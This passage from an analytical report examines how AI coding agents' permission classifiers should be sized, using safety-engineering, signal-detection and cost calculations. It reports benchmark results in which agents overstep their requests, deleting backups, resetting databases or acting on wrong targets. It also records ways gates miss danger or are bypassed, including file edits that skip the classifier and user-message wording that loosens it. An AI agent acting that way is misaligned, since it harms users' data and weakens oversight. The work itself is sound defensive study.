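| 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 1 in 1 million |
| 1 | 1% to 10% | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 1 in 10 million |

The company's ceiling of 0.4% falls in the band for level 2. A miss rate of 17% is too high even for level 1. If the provider's tolerance doesn't grow with its number of customers, its ceiling of 0.0004% is stricter than level 4.

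The percentages strictly apply only to functions that face no more than one demand a year. Intertek (2026), a testing and certification company, notes that such a function may sit idle for years. For busier functions, including the gate with its 25 attempts a year, the standard uses the rate of dangerous failures per hour. On that scale, one undetected catastrophe in ten years is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, just outside the lenient end of level 1, although the percentages put the same tolerance at level 2. Lundteigen and colleagues warn that the choice of measure can change the level, and that the process industry's version of the standard permits both measures for busy functions without guidance on which to use.

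For a gate, the probability per attempt seems the better measure. A stuck valve stays stuck until somebody finds and repairs it, so the plant can't have more accidents than the valve has breakdowns, however often the plant needs the valve. The electronic component maker Analog Devices gives the general rule that the rate of hazardous events cannot exceed the rate of undetected dangerous failures. A classifier, by contrast, makes separate errors on individual actions, so twice as many attempts will produce about twice as many misses. The verdict on a 17% miss rate is the same on either scale, because 4.25 catastrophes a year is almost 50 times the hourly limit for level 1.

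The comparison gives a sense of scale, but a gate with a 0.4% miss rate would not necessarily earn a level 2 certificate. The numerical bands cover random hardware failures, such as a component wearing out, and engineers can estimate how often those happen from long records of similar parts. A gate's misses are closer to what Rausand calls systematic failures, which have a definite cause and stop only when somebody changes the design. The software company itemis notes that nobody can meaningfully assign a probability to systematic faults, so the standard adds requirements for how developers build the system.

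That objection perhaps goes a little too far for a gate. Even if the gate always errs on the same attempts, an operator can still ask what share of its agents' attempts would get through. But that share depends on the mix of attempts as well as the gate, so a new model or a new set of permissions could change the miss rate without any change to the gate.

The formula also requires the safeguard to be independent of whatever causes the demand. Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?*, which reproduces explanatory text on the standard, says that without adequate independence, engineers have to account for failures with a common cause. A gate built on the agent's own judgment lacks that independence, because the same false beliefs may affect both the agent's choice of action and its judgment of the stakes.

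Suppose a gate misses 0.4% of the dangerous commands on an engineer's test list. Of the 25 attempts the company sees each year, 20 resemble those on the list. The other five come from misunderstandings that the gate shares, and it misses half of them. The company would then suffer about 2.6 undetected catastrophes a year, and the gate's real miss rate would be about 10%. In the formula, *m* has to be the miss rate on attempts by the company's own agents.

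These methods also don't allow for an opponent. In the training company Sassofia's (2023) definitions for aircraft safety assessments, the external events that engineers must consider include gusts, lightning and bird strikes but not sabotage. Unlike lightning, an attacker can look for weaknesses, and one who finds a kind of action that the gate misses can send it repeatedly.

Aviation regulators don't rely on the calculated probability alone, even when no attacker is involved. The FAA says a purely quantitative analysis is generally not enough to show that a failure is extremely improbable, because the inputs are too uncertain. It also requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe. An agent and a gate that share one false belief would probably not meet that requirement, however low the measured miss rate.

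### When some catastrophes are worse than others

So far every catastrophe has counted the same, but losing one customer database and leaking the whole company's data do very different amounts of damage. An operator can sort catastrophic actions into classes and give each class *i* its own base rate *p*ᵢ, miss rate *m*ᵢ and loss *L*ᵢ. The expected loss over the period is then *N* × Σ *p*ᵢ*m*ᵢ*L*ᵢ, which the operator keeps below a loss budget instead of keeping the count of catastrophes below *T*.

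Suppose 24 of the company's 25 attempts a year would each cost $1 million if the gate missed them, and the other would cost $100 million. All the figures in this table are invented.

| | Attempts a year | Loss if missed | Gate A | Gate B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miss rate, smaller catastrophes | 24 | $1 million | 1% | 0.3% |
| Miss rate, company-wide catastrophes | 1 | $100 million | 0.1% | 0.5% |
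| Overall miss rate | 25 | | 0.96% | 0.31% |
| Expected loss a year | | | $340,000 | $572,000 |

Gate B meets the 0.4% ceiling and Gate A doesn't, but Gate A has the lower expected loss because it is better at stopping the attempt that would do the most damage. Applying a single ceiling to all catastrophic actions could therefore lead the company to buy Gate B when Gate A is the better choice.

The losses have to be estimated in money or some other unit that can be added up. The scores on Anthropic's harm scale wouldn't work as weights, because they would count ten harms at level 7 as equal to seven at level 10, which nobody would accept.

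Expected loss doesn't show whether a company could survive a single large loss. Losing $1 million every year and losing $100 million once a century both average $1 million a year. A company with $40 million in reserves can plan for the first, but the second would bankrupt it before later good years could offset the loss. If such a loss happens once a century on average, the chance of bankruptcy within ten years is 9.5%. With one company-wide attempt a year, a gate that missed 17% of them would raise that chance to 82%.

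Companies usually deal with this problem by buying insurance, which replaces a rare ruinous loss with a steady premium. Insurance for losses caused by AI is becoming difficult to get. CSIS cites an April 2026 report that US state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. Specialist AI policies exist, but they cover at most $25 million to $50 million per customer. Even with a $50 million policy, the company in the example would have to find another $50 million, which is more than its reserves.

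A ruinous class of action therefore needs its own limit, regardless of any savings on smaller losses. The FAA's guidance sets a separate probability limit for each severity of failure instead of adding the severities together. The limit for "catastrophic" failures, which kill several people and usually destroy the aircraft, is 100 times lower than the limit for "hazardous" failures, which seriously injure or kill a small number of people.

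If the company took the same step, it would still tolerate 0.1 smaller catastrophes a year but only 0.001 ruinous ones, which is about a 1% chance in ten years. With one ruinous attempt a year, the ceiling on the miss rate for that class would be 0.1%. Gate A would just meet it, but Gate B's miss rate would be five times the ceiling. For the smaller catastrophes, the ceiling would be 0.1 / 24, or about 0.42%, which Gate B would meet and Gate A would not, so the company couldn't safely rely on either gate alone.

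## Balancing false alarms against misses

A gate that stopped every action would meet the 0.4% miss ceiling, but the agents would get nothing done. An operator therefore also needs a limit on false alarms, and then has to check whether any gate setting meets both limits.

### How often an alarm is real

Suppose the gate receives *N* actions, of which a share *p* are catastrophic. With a miss rate of *m*, it stops *N* × *p* × (1 − *m*) catastrophic actions. With a false-alarm rate of *f*, it also stops *N* × (1 − *p*) × *f* acceptable ones. Precision is the first number divided by the sum of the two, and *N* cancels:

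precision = *p*(1 − *m*) / [*p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*f*]

Bayes' rule converts the probability of an alarm given a catastrophic action into the probability of a catastrophic action given an alarm.

Anthropic measured a false-alarm rate of 0.4% on ordinary traffic for the same classifier that missed 17% of overeager actions. At the 500-developer company, a gate with those rates would stop about 400 acceptable actions a day, less than one per developer. Over a year it would raise 100,000 false alarms and catch about 21 of the 25 catastrophic attempts, so about one alarm in 4,800 would be real.

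Each alarm is still strong evidence. The odds that a stopped action is catastrophic equal the odds before the alarm multiplied by (1 − *m*) / *f*, which here is 0.83 / 0.004, or about 208. An alarm therefore raises the odds from one in a million to about one in 4,800, so a stopped action is still very unlikely to be catastrophic.

When catastrophic actions are this rare, the gate's precision depends almost entirely on its false-alarm rate. Catching every attempt would raise precision only to one in 4,000, while cutting false alarms by 90% would raise it to about one in 480, even with the miss rate still at 17%.

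### The same problem in psychology and computer security

Psychologists ran into this difficulty in the 1950s. Rosen (1954), in *Detection of Suicidal Patients*, used suicide to illustrate the limits of predicting any infrequent event. Meehl and Rosen (1955), in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, made the argument about psychological tests in general. *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments* recounts that Meehl and Rosen had noticed colleagues confusing the chance that a patient with a condition shows a certain sign with the chance that a patient with the sign has the condition. They wanted a test to produce more correct decisions than a clinician could make from the base rate alone.

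Almost any gate would make fewer correct decisions than one that allowed everything. If one action in a million is catastrophic, allowing everything is right 999,999 times in a million, while a gate with a 0.4% false-alarm rate is right about 996,000 times. A gate does better than allowing everything only if more than half of its alarms are real. But counting correct decisions treats a needless block and a lost database as equally bad, when any company would consider the lost database worse.

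*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applies Bayes' rule to software that watches computer logs for break-ins. Its example is a small site with a couple of dozen users, whose machines write a million log records a day. It assumes two attempted intrusions a day, each leaving ten records. Grouping the records into events of ten gives 100,000 events a day, two of which are intrusions, or one in 50,000.

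With a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 events, two-thirds of the alarms at this site would be real if the detector caught every intrusion, and 58% if it caught 70% of them. With a rate of one in 1,000, about 2% would be real at best. Axelsson concluded that a useful detector needs a false-alarm rate on the order of one in 100,000. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, the longer version from 2000, compares this requirement with published tests. Several detectors raised ten to a thousand times too many false alarms, though a few came close to the required rate.

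The 500-developer company's gate also handles 100,000 actions a day, but catastrophic attempts are 20 times rarer than Axelsson's intrusions. If the gate caught 83% of attempts and had his false alarm rate of one in 100,000, about one in 13 of its alarms would be real. To match his 58% precision, a gate that caught 70% of attempts could raise only one false alarm per two million actions, or one every 20 working days.

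Axelsson's standard rests on arithmetic and on a belief about how people respond to false alarms. A security officer could easily investigate one false alarm a day, and perhaps even 100, but he thought an officer who kept finding nothing would learn to ignore every alarm. He knew of no experiments on this in intrusion detection, but he cited studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and similar plants. From these he inferred that people would stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings were false. He also acknowledged that his base rate was subjective.

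He also points out the reverse problem, with actions that raise no alarm. About 99.99998% of the actions the company's gate allows would be harmless, but so would 99.9999% of its agents' actions without any gate. An operator therefore learns almost nothing about a gate from the share of allowed actions that turned out well.

### When false alarms are cheap

Axelsson assumed that a person would investigate each alarm, but in Claude Code's auto mode the agent usually handles a block on its own, and Anthropic says a false alarm results in a single retry. If that is right, a developer has little reason to mind that only one block in 4,800 prevents a catastrophe, because each of the other 4,799 causes a delay of a few seconds and often goes unnoticed.

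A deployment's **alarm budget** is the number of false alarms it can absorb in a stated period. The highest false-alarm rate the gate may have is this budget divided by the number of acceptable actions, which is nearly equal to the exposure. A company that would tolerate five needless retries per developer per day has a budget of 2,500 a day, or 2.5% of its 100,000 gated actions.

At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, about 18% of sessions with 50 gated actions would contain at least one false alarm. Gusto, a software company and Anthropic customer, sees a denial in about 10% of its sessions. If those sessions also had 50 gated actions and the denials were independent, that would correspond to a denial rate of about 0.2% per action.

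Careful human review uses up a budget much faster. If each alarm took ten minutes to investigate, 400 a day would occupy eight or nine full-time reviewers. Each would handle about 12,000 alarms a year, of which two or three would be real. If the alarms went to the developers instead, each developer would see a real one about once every 24 years.

At $120 an hour, the review would cost about $2 million a year. That is affordable if it prevents 21 catastrophes costing $1 million each, but the reviewers' attention is a weak point. In a test by Anthropic, people caught fewer planted commands after they had seen many prompts.

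A reviewer's mistakes add to the gate's. If the gate misses a share *m* of catastrophic actions and reviewers approve a share *a* of those it stops, the combined miss rate is *m* + (1 − *m*)*a*. If the gate missed only 0.4% of attempts but reviewers approved 5% of those it stopped, the combined miss rate would be 5.4%, and the company would again have more than one undetected catastrophe a year. A stricter gate could even raise the combined miss rate if its extra false alarms made reviewers careless enough.

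Reviewers might stay more alert than these figures suggest, because the gate would also prevent some minor damage. Tang and colleagues' logs contain about 1.3 cases of easily reversed damage per 1,000 gated actions, assuming 50 gated actions a session. If the gate stopped a tenth of those cases, it would make about 13 useful stops a day alongside 400 false alarms, so roughly one stop in 30 would be useful.

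Security teams can also cope with low precision by waiting. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* works out how long a firm should wait before acting on a signal that a user may be an intruder. Waiting makes sense when a suspect keeps producing evidence, but it wouldn't have helped PocketOS, which lost its storage volume to a single call. A gate can hold an action while it gathers more information, but it can't let the action run to see what happens next.

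### Moving the threshold

In *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000) use a test for glaucoma to explain the standard model of how a threshold trades misses for false alarms. Glaucoma is an eye disease that tends to raise the pressure in the eye. In their illustration, normal eyes have pressures from 0 to 40 units and diseased eyes from 10 to 50, so any threshold between 10 and 40 misclassifies some eyes.

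A gate scores each action by how suspicious it looks. Suppose the scores of acceptable actions follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve, and the scores of catastrophic actions follow another normal curve with the same width but a higher mean. The distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations, is called *d′* ("d-prime"). The larger *d′* is, the less the curves overlap.

Two measured error rates are enough to calculate *d′*. Let z(*x*) be the point on a standard normal curve that has a share *x* of the curve below it, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.975) is about 1.96. The false-alarm rate is the part of the acceptable curve above the threshold, which puts the threshold z(1 − *f*) standard deviations above that curve's peak. The miss rate is the part of the catastrophic curve below the threshold, which puts the threshold z(1 − *m*) below the other peak. The two distances add up to the gap between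 the peaks:

*d′* = z(1 − *f*) + z(1 − *m*)

Moving the threshold lengthens one distance and shortens the other by the same amount, so *d′* stays the same. Swets and colleagues give figures for breast-cancer screening that follow this pattern closely. With a strict threshold, a test finds 80 of 100 cancers and wrongly flags 20 of 100 women without cancer, which gives a *d′* of 1.68. With a more lenient threshold, it finds 95 cancers and wrongly flags 50 women, which gives 1.64. The test distinguishes women with cancer from those without it about equally well at both thresholds.

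A gate with 0.4% false alarms and 17% misses has a *d′* of 2.65 + 0.95, or about 3.6. This separation is wide enough that the gate would rate a randomly chosen catastrophic action as more suspicious than a randomly chosen acceptable one about 99.5% of the time.

It is still not enough for the company. A 0.4% miss rate requires a threshold 2.65 standard deviations below the catastrophic peak, which is only 0.95 above the acceptable one. The false-alarm rate is then about 17%. The two error rates have swapped, and the gate now stops 17,000 acceptable actions a day, or 34 per developer.

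If people had to review those alarms carefully, at ten minutes each, every developer would spend nearly six hours a day on them. Retries would also be blocked more often. Auto mode hands control to the user after three blocks in a row, which almost never happens by chance at a false-alarm rate of 0.4%. At 17%, it would happen in nearly one session in five, even if false alarms were independent. The company's developers would be interrupted about 360 times a day, nearly as often as if they had reviewed every alarm themselves at the old threshold.

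To hold both error rates at 0.4%, a gate would need a *d′* of about 5.3 (2.65 + 2.65). Changing the threshold does not raise *d′*, so gaining the missing 1.7 standard deviations requires a gate that distinguishes the actions better.

### How far to trust the curves

The 17% false-alarm rate is extrapolated from one measured point and depends heavily on the assumption that the curves have equal widths. Swets (1986), in *Form of Empirical ROCs in Discrimination and Diagnostic Tasks*, tested that assumption on data from experiments on vision, memory and learning, and from practical fields such as medical imaging and weather forecasting. He plotted catch rates against false-alarm rates, both converted to z values. Two normal curves of equal width would produce a straight line with a slope of 1. His lines were nearly straight, but their slopes mostly ranged from 0.5 to 1.5.

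Starting from the same 0.4% false-alarm rate and 17% miss rate, cutting misses to 0.4% would raise false alarms to about 6% if the slope were 1.5, but to about 77% if it were 0.5. A slope below 1 means that catastrophic actions vary more in how suspicious they look than acceptable ones do. That seems more likely for a gate, since some catastrophic actions are blatant and others look like routine maintenance.

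Without an assumption about the curves, the measured point establishes only that the company can do at least as well as it would by adding alarms at random. Any detector can lower its miss rate this way, and Axelsson uses the method as a sanity check on new detectors. A gate that misses 17% of attempts would miss 0.4% if it also stopped a random selection of about 98% of everything it now allows.

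The model is least reliable in the tails, far from the curves' peaks. Swets says the aberrations that unequal widths can produce are usually small and at the edges of the graph, but a gate for rare catastrophes has to operate there. A 0.4% miss rate depends on the one catastrophic action in 250 that looks most harmless. Anthropic's 17% comes from only 52 actions, so it provides no direct evidence about such cases.

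Suppose that 5% of catastrophic attempts look exactly like routine work to the gate, because it makes the same mistake as the agent about what they would do. The gate would then stop these attempts at the same rate as acceptable actions. To keep the overall miss rate at 0.4%, it would have to stop at least 92% of acceptable actions, even if it caught all the other catastrophic attempts. Such a small group would have almost no effect on a *d′* calculated from 52 cases.

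A single scale of suspicion may also misdescribe what a permission classifier does. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For instance, one user had asked the agent to clean up a pull request but had not mentioned a forced overwrite of the project's history. Requiring stronger evidence of consent would also block dangerous actions that users had requested. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions and found no change that did more good than harm.

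Rewording a gate's instructions can also change how well it separates actions it should block from those it should allow, not just its threshold. The classifier's fast first stage, used alone, has a false-alarm rate of 8.5% and a miss rate of 6.6%, which gives a *d′* of 2.9 rather than 3.6. An operator should therefore measure both error rates again after any change to the instructions.

The calculation shows that a gate that scores well at one threshold may be unusable at another, and it gives a rough idea of how much the gate would have to improve. The 17% itself shouldn't be used as a forecast for planning.

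### The cheapest threshold

A company that can put a price on both kinds of error can calculate which threshold costs least. McNeil, Keeler and Adelstein (1975) proposed choosing the cutoffs of medical tests in this way, with a different cutoff depending on whether the physician is concerned with health costs or financial ones. If a false alarm costs *c* and an undetected catastrophe costs *L*, the average cost per gated action is

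*p* × *m* × *L* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *c*

Lowering the threshold slightly prevents some catastrophes and adds some false alarms. At the cheapest threshold, the saving and the added cost are equal. The saving is proportional to *p* × *L* times the height of the catastrophic curve at the threshold, and the added cost to (1 − *p*) × *c* times the height of the acceptable curve. The ratio of the two heights must therefore be (1 − *p*)*c* / (*pL*). For normal curves of equal width, with the acceptable peak at 0 and the threshold at *t*, the ratio is exp(*d′t* − *d′*²/2). Solving for *t* gives

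*t* = *d′*/2 + ln[(1 − *p*)*c* / (*pL*)] / *d′*

The first term puts the threshold halfway between the peaks, and the second shifts it according to the base rate and the harm each kind of error does. The threshold rises, so the gate stops fewer actions, when catastrophes are rarer or false alarms are more harmful, and it falls when catastrophes are more harmful.

Suppose a false alarm costs $2, or one minute of a developer's time at $120 an hour, and a catastrophe costs $1 million. At one attempt per million actions, the expected loss without the gate is $1 per action, so the ratio of heights is $2 / $1, or 2. With a *d′* of 3.6, the threshold is 1.80 + 0.19, or about 2.0. The gate then has a false-alarm rate of about 2.3% and a miss rate of about 5.4%.

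| Threshold | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | False alarms per developer per day | Undetected catastrophes a year | Total cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the measured rates | 0.4% | 17% | 0.8 | 4.25 | $4.45 million |
| Cheapest | 2.3% | 5.4% | 4.6 | 1.3 | $2.5 million |
| At the miss ceiling | 17% | 0.4% | 34 | 0.1 | $8.6 million |

At the cheapest threshold, only about one alarm in 24,000 is real. Stopping these actions is still worth it, because 24,000 false alarms at $2 each cost $48,000, and the one real alarm can prevent a catastrophe that would cost $1 million. This threshold stops any action with more than a one in 500,000 chance of being catastrophic, which is only twice the base rate.

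The cheapest threshold still lets through 1.3 catastrophes a year, 13 times the company's stated limit of one in ten years. Meeting that limit requires a 0.4% miss rate, which is the cheapest choice only if a catastrophe costs about $43 million, with false alarms at $2 each. Managers who insist on the limit while valuing each catastrophe at $1 million should decide which figure they mean. They may well find that the $1 million estimate left out lost customers, lawsuits or the chance that the company would not survive.

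The same calculation can be used to find the false-alarm cost at which an existing threshold is the cheapest. If a catastrophe costs $1 million, a threshold that gives 0.4% false alarms and 17% misses is the cheapest when a false alarm costs about $21. That is roughly the cost of ten minutes' careful review, but far more than the cost of a retry. If a false alarm cost only ten cents, the cheapest threshold would give about 12% false alarms and 0.7% misses, and the gate would let through about one catastrophe every five and a half years.

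Anthropic's threshold may still not be too high. Most of its users' agents may attempt catastrophic actions less often than one time in a million, and a block may do more harm than forcing a retry. An agent that can't find another way to do its task leaves it unfinished, and developers who tire of blocks can switch the gate off. The thousandth false alarm in a week also probably does more harm than the first, although the formula gives them equal weight.

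### When no threshold meets both limits

An operator can check whether a gate is good enough without assuming anything about the shape of the curves. The operator sets the threshold so that false alarms just use up the alarm budget, then measures the miss rate. If the miss rate is above the ceiling, no threshold will work, because a lower one would exceed the budget and a higher one would miss at least as many attempts.

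An operator who has only one pair of error rates and can't adjust the threshold can use the normal curves to estimate the minimum *d′* the gate needs, which is z(1 − highest allowed false-alarm rate) + z(1 − miss ceiling). The table applies this formula to four possible alarm budgets at the company, with its miss ceiling of 0.4%. The last column gives the miss rate that a gate with a *d′* of 3.6 would have if it used the whole budget.

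| Alarm budget | False alarms a day | Highest false-alarm rate | *d′* needed | Miss rate at a *d′* of 3.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five retries per developer per day | 2,500 | 2.5% | 4.6 | 5% |
| One retry per developer per day | 500 | 0.5% | 5.2 | 15% |
| One full-time reviewer, ten minutes per alarm | 48 | 0.048% | 6.0 | 38% |
| As many false alarms as catastrophic attempts | 0.1 | 0.0001% | 7.4 | 87% |

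The gate fails in every row. Even with the largest budget, its miss rate is 12 times the ceiling, and a company that relied on one careful reviewer would let through nine or ten catastrophes a year. The last row is close to what Axelsson asked for, but a gate with a *d′* of 3.6 could meet it only if it missed most of the attempts it is meant to stop.

A different base rate could change this conclusion. If catastrophic attempts were ten times rarer, the same gate could meet the looser ceiling of 4% with a false-alarm rate of about 3.2%, or just over six retries per developer per day, which some companies would accept. If attempts were ten times more common, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 40%, which nobody would accept.

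At one attempt per million, though, the company has to find a better gate, reduce the number of attempts that reach it, or put other safeguards behind it. A better gate needs evidence that separates catastrophic actions from ordinary ones more clearly, such as whether a storage volume holds live data. If the company kept the false-alarm rate at 0.4%, that evidence would have to cut the gate's misses to about one-fortieth of what they are now.

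## What agents and permission classifiers have been measured to do

The company in the example can accept a gate that misses at most 0.4% of catastrophic attempts. To compare a published figure with that limit, an operator needs to know both how many dangerous actions the gate stopped and how many it let through. Tests of permission classifiers usually report both numbers, but studies of agents acting on their own judgment mostly count only the harmful actions the agents took.

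### Agents left to their own judgment

*SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 716 tasks in sandboxed software projects and checked what each agent had changed or leaked by the end. In 289 of the tasks, the project's files or tool outputs contained malicious instructions. In 186, the request was reasonable, but the agent could take a risky shortcut to complete it, such as resetting a whole database when a small migration would do. In the other 241, the project contained evidence, such as a README note, that carrying out the request directly would be unsafe.

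Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest rate of harm at 54.7%, followed by GPT-5.4 at 63.9%, and most of the open models fell between 70% and 80%. These rates exclude runs in which the model couldn't do the task or refused when a safe path existed. Harm was most common in the tasks with warnings, at 82.5% of runs across all models. That is a bad sign for gates based on an agent's own judgment of stakes, which depend heavily on the agent heeding warnings about production data. However, some agents may never have opened the file containing the warning.

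These figures give only a wide range for how often Opus 4.6 misses danger in its own actions. Of every 100 runs, about 47 ended in harm, 8 in a justified refusal and 31 in safe completion of the task. The agent missed 55% of the dangers if it spotted and avoided the danger in every safe completion, and 86% if it did so in none of them. In 9% of the runs where it did harm, it acknowledged the risk only afterwards.

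The rate of harm depends heavily on the scoring and the model. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reran 682 of the tasks with a corrected scorer that removes false positives. DeepSeek-V3.2 did harm in 52.7% of them, compared with about 69% of all its runs in the original study. A newer model, GLM-5.3-Flash, did harm in 19.7%. The rates for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 may therefore be too high, and their developers have since released stronger models.

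*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents go beyond an innocent request when permission checks are off. In one scenario, the agent is asked to tidy a folder containing junk files and an old backup with the only copy of some production credentials. Three of the four agent products deleted the backup.

Across 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI overstepped in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the model. OpenHands, which tends to ask before continuing, overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 1.1% to 27.7% of runs, depending on which product it ran in. So a company can't assume that a model will be as cautious in the company's setup as it was in someone else's test.

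The wording of the request also mattered. Claude Code never overstepped when the prompt spelled out what it was allowed to touch, but it overstepped in 17.1% of the same scenarios when Qu and colleagues removed only that passage. A company that tests its agents with carefully worded requests could easily miss overstepping that occurs when its developers type something like "clean this up". *SNARE* (2026), a later benchmark of the same behaviour, reports overeager actions in 19.5% of benign tasks.

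*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing whether agents respond to stakes. Its 69 tasks involve running and releasing software, such as deleting stale branches or rolling back a release. Each task is phrased in 32 ways, for a total of 2,208 prompts. The phrasings vary in how clearly the user states the action and how precisely they name its target, and in whether the operation affects a contained system or a shared one where a mistake would spread and couldn't be undone. The agents ran without confirmation prompts. In 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they took action, they acted on the wrong target or did more than the task required.

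Vague targets caused most of the wrong-target errors, but cues about how far the damage could spread barely reduced the agents' readiness to act. An agent that gated itself by stakes would have been much less ready to act on the shared systems. However, nobody asked these agents to rate the stakes, so they may have recognized that the stakes were higher and acted anyway, perhaps because they took the lack of confirmation prompts to mean that the user didn't want interruptions.

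Instructions can make agents hold back more often, but not necessarily at the right times. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) gave agents 200 reports of bugs that somebody had already fixed. The agents changed the code anyway in 35% to 65% of cases. Telling the agents that doing nothing was acceptable reduced these changes substantially, but it also made the agents more passive when an earlier fix had failed and the code still needed work.

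| Share of cases in which the agent left the code alone | Bug already fixed (correct) | Earlier fix had failed (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, plain bug report | 65% | 71% |
| Sonnet 4.6, told it may do nothing | 81% | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, plain bug report | 61% | 77% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, told it may do nothing | 89% | 94% |

Both models left broken code alone at least as often as working code. The two columns come from different sets of bugs, so the comparison is rough, but the prompt seems to have changed how readily the agents edit code without making them better at telling broken code from working code. More reasoning hardly helped. GPT-5.4 mini correctly left the code alone in 61.5% of cases at its lowest reasoning effort and 65.8% at its highest, a difference within the margin of error. The study is about whether to act at all, and a needless edit is rarely dangerous, so its rates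 don't directly measure how well agents judge stakes.

*SABER*, *Overeager Coding Agents* and *Coding Agents Are Guessing* all report how often agents caused harm or overstepped, but not how often they considered a danger and avoided it. The closest result to a miss rate for self-assessment is a secondary finding in Wu and colleagues' paper. They gave an agent running on GLM-5.3-Flash 102 tasks in which a routine-looking tool also destroys a file the project needs. The agent worked on YoloFS, a file system that shows it a summary of its changes after each command and lets it undo them. The agent undid changes in 66 runs. In the other 36 it undid nothing, and 33 of those ended in harm.

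This agent left about a third of the damage in place even though it had an accurate account of what it had just done. Gating a command is harder because there are no changes to inspect yet.

### Auto mode's two stages

Claude Code's auto mode sends an action to its slower second stage only if the fast first stage has flagged it. Both stages read the same text except for the final instruction. The second stage can clear a flagged action but can't block one that the first stage has passed, so the full gate misses at least as much as the first stage alone.

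Anthropic published these results in March 2026:

| | False alarms on 10,000 real tool calls | Misses on 52 real overeager actions | Misses on 1,000 synthetic leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage clears about 95% of the first stage's false alarms, but it also clears about 11% of the overeager actions and 4% of the leaks that the first stage rightly flagged. If the 500-developer company ran the first stage alone, it would get 8,500 false alarms a day, or 17 per developer. At a miss rate of 6.6%, it would still have about 1.7 undetected catastrophes a year, 16 times its tolerance.

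The tool calls came from Anthropic employees. The 52 overeager actions are in the set only because somebody noticed them, so the set leaves out any dangerous action that looked fine to everyone. If the classifier tends to miss the same actions people do, its true miss rate is higher than 17%. The true rate could also be lower, since 17% of 52 is only about nine actions and the measured rate could be high by chance.

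The synthetic leaks include uploads of sensitive data, pushes to untrusted code repositories and credentials hidden in web addresses, many of them obfuscated. The classifier caught more of these, perhaps because sending secrets to an unfamiliar address is suspicious almost regardless of what the user asked for. Deletions are harder to judge because developers routinely delete things.

### Seeing the danger and misreading consent

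In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misjudged what the user had consented to. It read too much into broad requests, and it sometimes treated the user's approval of one action as permission for similar ones later.

An outside test suggests that the classifier gives a lot of weight to the user's words. *Ajar* (2026) recorded auto mode's verdicts on particular tool calls by putting an instruction to make each call into the agent's background instructions. When the same instruction was in the user's message instead, auto mode allowed every call tested. A user would want this for most calls, but a loosely worded request can therefore disable much of the gate.

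These results suggest that a model is better at judging how dangerous an action is than whether the user authorised it. If so, a gate that stopped every dangerous action, authorised or not, would have caught most of the overeager actions that auto mode missed. Anthropic tested a similar gate, a version of the classifier that read only the agent's tool calls and not the user's messages. It had the lowest miss rate of any version, but it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

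Those extra stops might be tolerable if the gate stopped only the gravest actions. Anthropic found that 0.8% of actions on its public API were irreversible. At that rate, stopping every irreversible action would interrupt each developer once or twice a day. But only a person can confirm that the user wants a dangerous action, so such a gate would depend on how carefully people answer its prompts.

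Anthropic also tried giving the classifier the agent's own messages and the tool outputs, but this made it worse at catching overeager actions. Anthropic thinks a longer transcript is harder to read and gives the agent's framing more room to influence the classifier's decision. That counts against letting an agent assess its own stakes, because an agent can't avoid reading its own framing.

Anthropic has since changed the classifier in ways that partly address this. The classifier now receives the current state of the repository before a command that could discard uncommitted work, and it is told before a push whether the destination is public or private. Some actions, such as sending secrets outside the company, are now in a category it should never approve, whatever the user says. The March figures predate these changes, so the current miss rate on overeager actions could well be lower.

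### How 17% and 81% can both be correct

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode in April on deliberately ambiguous tasks. A user might ask the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" in a queue where other people's jobs have nearly identical names. A fixed rule determined which jobs the request covered. Across 128 prompts, the agent, running on Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 actions that changed something. Another model compared each action with the rule, and its verdicts matched a human checker's on 44 of 50 sampled actions.

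| | All actions | Actions the classifier read | File edits it never saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe and blocked | 27 | 27 | 0 |
| Unsafe and allowed | 115 | 64 | 51 |
| Safe and blocked | 22 | 22 | 0 |
| Safe and allowed | 89 | 47 | 42 |
| Miss rate | 81.0% | 70.3% | 100% |
| False-alarm rate | 19.8% | 31.9% | 0% |

Auto mode exempts edits inside the project from the classifier on the assumption that version control can reverse them, but in this benchmark some project files recorded the state of live resources, such as which jobs were running. When an agent couldn't find the usual command for cancelling a job or deleting stored data, it often edited one of these files to remove the entry. These edits bypassed the classifier, though the agent wasn't trying to evade it.

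A company could close that gap by sending edits of such files to the classifier, but the classifier did hardly better on the actions it did read. It blocked 30% of the unsafe ones and 32% of the safe ones. Its *d′*, a measure of how well it separates the two kinds of action, was therefore about zero, compared with 3.6 on Anthropic's data. Retries inflate the false-alarm rate somewhat, because agents sent blocked restart commands again one at a time, and each attempt was counted separately.

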